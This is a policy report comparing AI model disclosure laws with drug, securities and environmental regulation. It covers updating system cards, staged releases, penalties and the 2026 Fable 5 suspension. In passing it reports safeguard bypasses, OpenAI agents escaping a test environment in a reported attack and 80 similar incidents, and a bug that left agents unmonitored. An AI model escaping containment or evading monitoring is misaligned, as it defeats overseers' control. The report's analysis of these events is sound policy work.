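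Trump created the task force on October 4 and gave it 120 days, so its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027. Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority and wants a process that lets companies and agencies identify harms and coordinate their response. A federal office could help when separate authorities reach different conclusions, a problem drug regulators know well. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared regulators in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain. Of the 53 drugs that prompted a warning or withdrawal in at least one country, only 17 prompted action by all four regulators. Offices in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels could also reach different conclusions about the same model.

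### Reporting an incident without correcting the card

In SB 53, the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that the governor and legislators can see them, but companies may have trade secrets removed first. Everyone else gets an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary. An incident reported that month might not appear in a summary until a year later, and readers would not know which model was involved.

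Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model's safeguards blocked 99 percent of requests for help with dangerous viruses. Six weeks after release, a user finds a phrasing that defeats the safeguards most of the time. The developer confirms it, but nobody has been hurt. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to file an incident report, because finding a weakness is not an incident. It does not have to publish a new transparency report either, because it has not modified the model. It can leave the 99 percent figure in the card, and a hospital choosing a model that week would rely on it.

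SB 53's ban on misleading statements might cover risks found after release, but the law does not settle the question. A lawyer could argue that a developer repeats the claims in its model card every day it leaves the card online. The developer would answer that it described its tests truthfully and that the law requires the report only at deployment.

The EU's Code comes closer to the drug rule. It requires a company to update its Model Report when the company has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and mentions serious incidents and near misses as possible reasons. The new weakness would probably qualify. But the report goes to the AI Office, so the hospital would still see the old figure.

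In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that officials need adverse event reports because no safety policy can prevent every harm. They also expected that existing regulators could act on some of what the reports revealed. A bank regulator could act on a report of a faulty lending tool, for example, but that report would not help a customer who is reading an outdated model card.

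### When should a system card change?

A law could require developers to amend a system card within a fixed time, such as 15 days, when one of these things happens:

- The developer reports an incident involving the model to any government.
- New evidence contradicts a statement in the card, whether the developer, a customer or an outside researcher found it.
- The developer learns that many people use the model for something risky that the card did not assess, such as calculating drug doses.
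- Another company discloses a weakness that also affects this model.

The second trigger would cover the hospital's problem. It needs some standard of evidence, or developers would have to respond to every complaint posted online. Drug companies may need data from many patients to tell a side effect from a coincidence, but AI developers can often repeat the request a user describes and see what the model does. A duty to amend the card once they have reproduced the problem would therefore cause less delay than the causal rule does for drugs. It would work less well for rare failures that depend on a long conversation or a customer's private software.

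The last trigger addresses a problem that Lasser and colleagues found in drug labels. Several heart drugs called beta blockers can worsen heart disease if a patient stops taking them suddenly. One gained a boxed warning about this in 1983, another in 1985 and a third in 1987, while three similar drugs had none. The FDA now aims to write to every affected company on the same day. An office that received AI incident reports could do the same, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's.

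Developers should be able to add a warning immediately, as drug companies can. Removing or softening one should take longer. To prevent companies from quietly deleting embarrassing results, the law could require them to publish their evidence, wait 30 days before making the change, and keep the old wording available.

Officials would also need a way to settle disputes. The FDA's 90 days could take up to 30 percent of a model's useful life. Ten days to respond and ten to discuss would be more suitable. In the meantime, the office would publish a short notice that it disputes part of the card. SB 53 gives no official this power.

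### Too many warnings

*New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* followed 37 cancer drugs whose labels began with an average of 5.1 warnings and had 8.5 after ten years. Each addition may have been justified, but doctors have limited time to read them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that hospital doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer safety alerts about risky prescriptions. Ignoring them was often reasonable because some were irrelevant to the patient, but doctors may learn to dismiss the important ones too.

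AI developers could create the same problem faster, because they regularly find ways around their own safeguards. A card with 200 amendments would be useless to most customers. Lawyers would also encourage over-warning, because a company that has listed a danger is harder to sue for hiding it.

Sorting the amendments by importance would reduce the burden. A change that could lead a customer to stop using a model, or to use it differently, should appear at the top of the card and be emailed to business customers. The rest could go into a dated list at the end. Lasser and colleagues also wanted drug labels to highlight and date each change. Developers would decide where each change goes, so an auditor should sometimes check the list for changes that belong at the top.

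### Warnings that help attackers

A new drug warning about liver damage rarely helps anyone cause harm, but an exact account of how a user defeated a model's protections could, so the developer has to warn customers without publishing instructions.

Software companies have long had this problem with security flaws. Researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the company, give it a limited time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publish the details. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could likewise block the new trick before describing it. In the example above, it could correct the 99 percent figure at once, tell officials how the trick works, and publish the method after the repair. Criminals would still learn from the correction that a weakness exists, but not how to find it.

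Delaying disclosure is harder to justify once attackers know the method, because silence then protects only the company's reputation and leaves hospitals and banks less prepared than their attackers. A law could therefore end the delay when the method becomes public or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Someone other than the developer should approve any extension. Similarly, under the SEC's rule on reporting hacks, only the attorney general can decide that immediate disclosure would endanger the public.

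This plan does not work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair downloaded copies. Waiting would not make publication safer, and it would leave businesses running the model without knowing about the weakness. The developer should immediately tell them about the danger and any protection they can add themselves, and should permanently keep the working method for exploiting the weakness out of the card.

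## Must everyone be told at the same time?

Since 2000, securities law has generally required a company that gives important news to selected investors to tell everyone, so that those investors don't get a head start. Frontier AI developers often release models and safety findings in stages instead. This sometimes protects the public, for example by giving a hospital time to repair its software before criminals learn how to break into it.

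### Regulation FD

Companies used to tell favored analysts and large investors about their results before anyone else. According to the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), people who heard early could make a profit or avoid a loss at the expense of everyone else. Managers could also use the information as a reward. Companies sometimes stopped inviting analysts who had criticized them to calls, which gave other analysts a reason to avoid criticism. The SEC responded with Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which took effect on October 23, 2000.

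The rule applies when senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, give information that is material to investors and not yet public to brokers, investment advisers, funds, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If they do so knowingly, the company must publish the information at the same time. If they do so by mistake, the company must publish it promptly.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* section sets the limit for prompt disclosure at 24 hours or the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. The clock starts when a senior official learns of an accidental disclosure and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and not public. A company that discovers an accidental disclosure on Friday evening therefore has until Monday morning.

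The Code of Federal Regulations' *General rule regarding selective disclosure* exempts three kinds of disclosure:

- to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants
- to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential
- through most documents and conversations in a registered offering, which the Securities Act already regulates

The SEC's first draft of the rule covered disclosure to anyone outside the company. Critics objected that this would interfere with ordinary business, so the SEC limited the rule to disclosures to people likely to trade on the information or advise others who do. Companies can still talk privately to customers, suppliers, reporters and government agencies.

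The confidentiality exception has no time limit. A company can discuss a merger with another firm for months without publishing anything, if the other firm agrees to keep what it learns confidential. The other firm gains little unfair advantage in the market, because trading on that information could be illegal insider trading.

### AT&T's phone calls

In March 2016, AT&T learned that its smartphone sales had fallen more than expected. Its quarterly revenue would miss analysts' estimates by more than $1 billion, according to Mondaq (2022). The SEC (2022) alleged that three investor relations executives then privately phoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures. AT&T's own documents had warned such staff that investors generally considered this type of information material. The analysts cut their forecasts, and on April 26 AT&T reported results that beat the new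 average. Ordinary investors did not know that the company had helped to lower expectations.

The SEC sued in March 2021. The judge rejected AT&T's legal challenges to Regulation FD but would not rule for either side without a trial, because a jury might find that the executives had not knowingly or recklessly broken the rule, as Mondaq's *SEC Settles Regulation FD Matter With AT&T* explains. In December 2022, more than six years after the calls, AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, the largest penalty in a Regulation FD case. The executives agreed to pay $25,000 each, and none of the defendants admitted or denied the allegations.

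### Did the rule work?

Most of the evidence suggests that Regulation FD reduced selective disclosure without ending it. Kitchens, Parham and Yung (2024), in *Is news really news?*, studied how much individual share prices moved independently of the wider market. Before the rule, these movements were almost as large on days without company news as on days with it, which suggests that some investors were trading on private information. After the rule, the movements shifted toward news days. The same shift happened in the European Union when similar rules began in 2005, but not in Japan or Australia, which had no such rules during the study period. The internet and the end of the dot-com boom therefore probably don't explain the change.

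Some investors still seem to hear early. Campbell, Twedt and Whipple (2016), in *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?*, examined trading in the hour before and the hour after publication of the filings companies made to comply with the rule. About 20 percent of the unusual trading came in the hour before. When the news was bad and important, price changes in that hour predicted those in the hour after. Trading records cannot show who told whom, but guesswork is unlikely to explain that pattern.

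Companies also appear to respond to the risk of punishment. In 2005 the SEC lost its first court case under the rule, against the software company Siebel Systems. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Fisch and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts' reports then became more informative, especially after private meetings. The effect faded once the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009.

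Opponents had predicted that nervous companies would say less. *Regulation FD* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013) reviewed the research and found this "chilling effect" among small and high-technology companies, but not for the average company. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms* describes a study which found that small companies, with an average market value of $71 million, lost 17 percent of the analysts who followed them, while big companies gained 7 percent. Raising money also became more expensive for the small companies.

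However, Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2004) found that trading costs caused by unequal information fell around earnings announcements, with the largest drop for smaller stocks. Both results could be true, because fewer analysts may follow a small company while the remaining investors compete on more equal terms.

### Who learned what about Mythos and Astra

A developer may give a new model to government testers and outside evaluators first, then to selected companies, then to paying customers. The public may get the safety information before, with or after the model. Two releases in 2026 followed quite different orders.

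| Model and date | Who | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 24 | Anthropic's staff | An early version of the model |
| Before April 7 | Outside testers, including government organizations | The model, for safety tests |
| Several weeks before April 7 | Some partner companies | The model, for security work |
| April 7 | The public | The system card, but not the model |
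| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | An offer of access, if they met security requirements |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | A limited set of organizations | The model |
| The following days | Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers | The model, without its strongest hacking abilities |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was the company's first for a model it did not offer for general sale. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. The public could read about its dangers on the day Anthropic announced its partner program, but some partners had already been using the model for weeks. Under SB 53, the report would arguably have been due when those partners first got access, unless they were mainly evaluating the model or helping to develop it.

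Astra's phased release was much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got the model first and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Only trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity features. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says OpenAI limited the first stage to businesses so they could address vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities take longer than a few days to fix, so withholding the strongest cybersecurity features probably gave more protection than the order of release.

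Government testers do not always get early access to a model. Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September release, although the institute had tested the previous version (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Officials who receive a model early may keep their findings confidential, as the FDA does with drug trial filings.

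### Time for repairs

The best reason for telling some people before others comes from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software industry's practice of repairing flaws before publishing them. Immediate publication would help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker might need only an afternoon to use a flaw, while the maker has to write a repair and thousands of customers have to install it.

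Anthropic followed this practice with Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the written details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. Anthropic could then show what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

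*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99 percent of the flaws still needed attention at launch. On launch day, the independent software developer Simon Willison wrote that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws of their own, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start was valuable but temporary.

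Early access can also be a commercial favor. The Mythos partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose fixes protect everyone who installs their updates. They also included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could gain an advantage over competitors that don't have the model. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* that Astra's early users included Canva, which makes design software. A developer may reasonably let an important customer try a product early, but it should not call that a safety measure.

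The easiest way to tell early access for security work from early access for commercial advantage is to ask whether outsiders benefit. When Microsoft uses early access to repair Windows, a hospital that never had access to the model is safer. If a company uses it to build a better product, its competitors' customers gain nothing. A regulator could also check whether the contract limits early users to security work and specifies when the restriction will end.

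### What an AI rule could borrow

Regulation FD would do little for AI safety if it were copied word for word. It exists to make share trading fair, and it deliberately doesn't cover disclosures to customers and governments, who are usually the first outsiders to receive a model. It also applies only to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. If an executive of such an AI developer told a hedge fund that a failed safety test would delay an important model, the developer would probably have to tell the public. It could tell a large customer the same thing privately, unless that customer was also likely to trade on the news.

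Lawmakers could instead require a developer that gives a safety finding to one customer to publish it at the same time. Like Regulation FD, which does not require a company to sell shares to everyone at once, such a rule could require equal access to information without requiring equal access to models. If a developer tells a bank that its model's safeguards often fail in very long conversations, a hospital using the same model needs that warning just as much. The developer could still withhold details that would help an attacker.

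The confidentiality exception would need to be narrower for AI. A fund that agrees to secrecy generally gives up the chance to trade on what it learns, but a bank that promises to keep an AI safety finding secret gives up almost nothing, because it can still protect its own computers or switch to another model. If any customer could qualify by signing, developers would put the promise in every large contract. The exception should cover only people who need the information to test the model, fix a problem or advise the developer.

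It would also need a time limit. Twenty-four hours would be enough to publish an ordinary finding that an employee had given to one customer by mistake. The 90 days customary for software flaws would be better for a flaw that attackers could use. Anthropic promised in April to report publicly on its Mythos program within 90 days, by July 6, but no law required it to.

Regulation FD's effect on small companies is a reason for caution. A small developer might show outside testers less if any conversation could force it to publish. Exempting these conversations from immediate disclosure would avoid this, but the public would then depend on what the testers could publish later.

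### Publishing what outside assessors find

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to handle the results, and in all four the developer would see the findings first.

| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
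| No information | Nothing, not even that the assessment happened | No public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may assume that the developer passed |
| Summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limits and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Detailed report | The methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

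One proposal recommends detailed reports from evaluators at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any deletion affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

Existing agreements are weaker. When the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, the company could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. A separate METR report on four developers left out some supporting context without marking every removal.

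Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings, although the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad. If lawmakers made assessments compulsory, developers would no longer need this incentive.

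A quarterly report is also too slow for some findings. During its assessment at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some of the company's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Once a company has fixed such a bug and checked the fix, it has little security reason to wait three months before telling the public.

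## What happens when disclosure is late or missing?

A company that sells shares before its registration statement takes effect may have to refund buyers. In California, a frontier developer that publishes its transparency report six weeks after launch risks a fine of up to $1 million. A refund takes away what the company gained by selling early, while a capped fine may cost a developer less than delaying the launch would have. Drug law and environmental law also allow a drug or project to be halted when disclosure is late, although courts hesitate to halt a project that is already running.

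### Securities: refunds and lost privileges

Under Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act, someone who buys a security that was sold illegally, such as without the required registration, has one year after the violation to return it and recover the price with interest, minus any dividends. Someone who paid $10,000 for shares now worth $4,000 can get the $10,000 back. The buyer does not have to show that anyone lied or that the missing disclosure caused the loss.

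Investors will keep shares that rise and return shares that fall, so the seller carries the market risk for a year. Salesforce warned about this possibility after its chief executive's 2004 interview. But buyers can sue only whoever sold them the security or solicited the purchase for financial gain.

Other sections of the Securities Act cover disclosure that was on time but wrong. Under Section 11, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. Section 12(a)(2) covers misleading prospectuses and sales talk. Sellers can defend themselves by showing reasonable care. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have, and within three years in total.

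The SEC can also issue a stop order, which suspends a misleading registration statement and makes further sales under it illegal.

Companies that file their regular reports late can lose access to a faster way of selling shares. A company can get five extra days for a quarterly report and 15 for an annual one. If it misses those dates too, it generally cannot file a new short-form shelf registration until it has reported on time for 12 months. It can still sell shares, but it has to write a long registration statement and wait for the SEC to act on it. The penalty applies without a lawsuit or proof of harm, and it is more severe for companies that need to raise money quickly.

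### Drugs: strong powers over sales, weak ones over results

Selling an unapproved drug is illegal, so the FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The government can ask a court for permission to seize the stock or for an order forbidding further sales, and it can prosecute the people responsible.

Stopping an approved drug is harder, because the company can demand a hearing before the FDA withdraws approval. Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after its failed trial. The health secretary can suspend approval first and hold the hearing afterwards, but only if the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". Secretary Joseph Califano did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

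A company that refuses an FDA order to change a drug's label faces statutory fines of up to $250,000 for the first 30 days after written notice. The limit doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in one proceeding. Inflation adjustments have raised these figures. Even the maximum is small compared with a successful drug's revenue, but the company also loses the right to sell the drug until it complies.

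Patients can sue over a missing warning. The Vermont jury in *Wyeth v. Levine* awarded Diana Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. Unlike most of the other remedies, a lawsuit compensates the injured person, but the money comes years after the injury.

Enforcement of the deadlines for publishing trial results has been much weaker. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to post results under American law, only 41 percent had met the one-year deadline and 64 percent had posted results at all. The government could fine late companies $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress created the duty.

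The power to refuse approval does not help when a company leaves results unpublished, because the company can carry on as before unless an official decides to pursue it. Similarly, an AI developer can release a model without a transparency report and wait to see whether anyone sues.

### Environmental reviews: the project may keep running

When an agency approves a project without an adequate environmental review, a court can cancel ("vacate") the approval or leave it in place while the agency repairs the study. Judges usually weigh how serious the mistake was against the disruption that cancelling would cause. Since *Seven County*, a gap in an EIS may not be enough for a court to cancel an approval.

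Opponents need an injunction to stop the activity itself, and two Supreme Court decisions made injunctions harder to get. In one of them, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups objected to Navy sonar training off southern California, which they said harmed whales. The Navy had not written an environmental impact statement. The Court still lifted the restrictions that the Navy had appealed. It held that opponents must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction.

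*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller. The Agriculture Department had allowed unrestricted planting without an EIS. A judge cancelled that decision and banned almost all new planting until the department finished one. The Supreme Court overturned the ban by seven votes to one, because a missing EIS does not automatically justify an injunction. But the cancellation stood, so the seed remained illegal to plant until the department acted again.

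Cancellation was enough in the alfalfa case because farmers needed the department's permission to plant more. It had much less effect on the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which was already in the ground. The Army Corps of Engineers had given the company an easement (a right to cross federal land) beneath Lake Oahe on the Missouri River. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which takes its water from the lake, sued over the lack of an EIS. Oil began to flow in June 2017.

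In March 2020 Judge James Boasberg ordered the Corps to write an EIS, because it had not answered experts' criticisms of its estimates of the risk of a leak. In July he cancelled the easement and told the company to empty the pipeline within 30 days. Before the deadline, the D.C. Circuit suspended the order to empty the pipeline. In January 2021 it agreed that the Corps needed an EIS and that the easement was invalid, but it overturned the shutdown order because Boasberg had not applied the test from *Monsanto*.

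The pipeline was then crossing federal land without permission. The Corps could have tried to remove it but chose not to, and in May 2021 Boasberg refused a new request for a shutdown because the tribe had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The Corps published its final EIS in December 2025, more than five and a half years after the order to write one, and the pipeline carried oil throughout that time. The Corps recommended letting the pipeline stay with extra conditions.

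A court might treat a widely used AI model similarly. The longer the model has been on sale, the more businesses depend on it, and the more disruption a judge would have to weigh against a missing report. A developer could therefore improve its legal position by launching before it files the report.

### What a $1 million fine means to an AI developer

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies can be fined for filing a report late or not at all, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or not following their own framework. New York's original bill set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the replacement text cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The European Commission can fine the provider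 of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fines compare as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
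| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

California's maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer.

The fine should be compared with the gain from launching early rather than with total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came out 22 days after the model. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue delayed a model that brings in a tenth of it by 22 days, it would postpone about $300 million in revenue. Most of those customers would probably keep paying for an older model in the meantime. But if even 1 percent of the money depended on the launch date, waiting would cost the company $3 million, three times the fine.

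SB 53 does not state that each day of delay counts as a new violation. If it did, a 22-day delay would bring fines of up to $22 million. Another option is to have the fine double while the company fails to comply, as drug-label fines do.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports under SB 53, but they may face no fine for a late or missing one because the penalty clause names only large developers. Only the attorney general can bring a case under that clause. The state could perhaps use its general Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

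Developers have reasons besides fines to publish on time. Most large developers issued system cards before any law required it, and a company that openly breaks the law may lose business customers or attract harsher rules. But those pressures did not prevent delays in publishing system cards in 2025.

### When the report is false

A developer that publishes on time but misleads its readers can face several kinds of lawsuit. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also bars large developers from misleading the public about how they follow their frameworks. New York prohibits false statements in reports to officials.

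Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that investors can also compare these documents with what a company tells the market. Their example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to report the accident to regulators, and the full story came out after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let their main claims proceed, partly because the regulatory record differed from the public account.

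The judge also let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", which engineers define precisely, but not over the claim that they were "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public. That is sensible legal advice, but a system card written that way would give readers less to check.

These suits became a real threat to Anthropic when it sold shares in November 2026. But they compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, so a developer that hid a danger to people who aren't investors might owe its shareholders a great deal without owing anything to the people it endangered.

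### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

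California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July. He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed the lawsuit on November 16.

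California Attorney General Bonta is suing OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that the attack was one of 80 known incidents and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escapes. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

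Bonta wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Both would do more than an SB 53 fine, because an order can control future conduct and giving up the profits removes the gain. He also wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be only $200,000.

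When a company has misled many people, courts can count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 240,000 communications at $1,250 each. The state had sued under the same law and a related one on false advertising. If a judge accepted Bonta's claim of deception and counted OpenAI's promises that way, the company could owe far more under the old consumer law than under the new AI law.

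### The June 2026 suspension

The most drastic American action against a released model was not a penalty for late disclosure. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 went to selected security partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone that night.

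The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license to export something. Officials do not have to publish the letter, invite comments or explain a standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler told Congress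 that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

Anthropic disputed this account. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given no details when they asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

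The company later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. This is the most specific evidence either side has published, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake. The government has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with it.

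On June 26 the department let named American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It had also agreed to detect security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

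The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval, argued that this was worse than formal licensing. A licensing agency has to give reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can appeal. In this case, it complained, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to sell or what would make them safe enough. It also warned that an administration could use such a power against companies it disliked. Kessler's testimony gives the complaint some support. When asked how the government could make the next company take part in its voluntary reviews, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

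The government's best argument is speed. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, criminals could have used it while officials drafted rules and invited comments. But drug law shows that a quick stop can still have a published standard. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately, and the company then gets a hearing on whether it is an imminent hazard. Anthropic had to negotiate in private instead. Its own draft bill would let only a federal judge suspend a model and would bar every other official from doing so, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

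No court ruled on whether the order was legal. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it, but dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company, confirms this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never sees the model. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its control.

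### Models that can be switched off, and weights that cannot

The order worked within hours because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled. It also harmed customers who had done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might find the models built into sales tools or programming systems they relied on, and would have to switch to another model. A less disruptive order could block new sign-ups until the developer publishes its report, while existing customers keep their access.

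Export law seems to fit downloadable weights better, because anyone who receives them receives the technology itself. A license requirement could stop a developer from publishing them. But export rules generally exempt software that a company has already published widely, so the department might have no power over the weights a week after release. That power would also have little practical use. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods pass through a few controllable points. A court could order the developer and popular download sites to remove the files, but existing copies would keep working.

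| Remedy | Model on the developer's own computers | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Ends access within hours | Ends new downloads from sites that obey |
| Refund | Gives customers back their fees | Returns little or nothing if the download was free |
| Fine that grows daily until the report appears | Pushes the developer to publish | Also pushes the developer to publish, and users can still act on the report |
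| Surrender of profits | Removes the gain from launching early | Removes only what the developer earned, which may be little |
| Lawsuits by injured people | The developer's records may show what happened | Victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used |
| Loss of a faster or shorter procedure for the next release | Costs the developer time later | Costs the developer time later |

A late report is still useful to businesses running an open-weight model, so a fine that grows daily works better than a one-time fine. The growing fine gives the developer a reason to publish even after the deadline.

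Late reporters in securities law lose a privilege, and a similar penalty would work equally well for both kinds of release if the developer plans to release again. A developer that missed a deadline could lose the right to use short supplements for a year, which would matter a great deal to a company that releases something every month. The penalty would not affect a small company that publishes one powerful set of weights and then closes, and that company may have no money to pay a fine or compensate a victim. Only a rule that applies before publication could stop it from releasing the weights.
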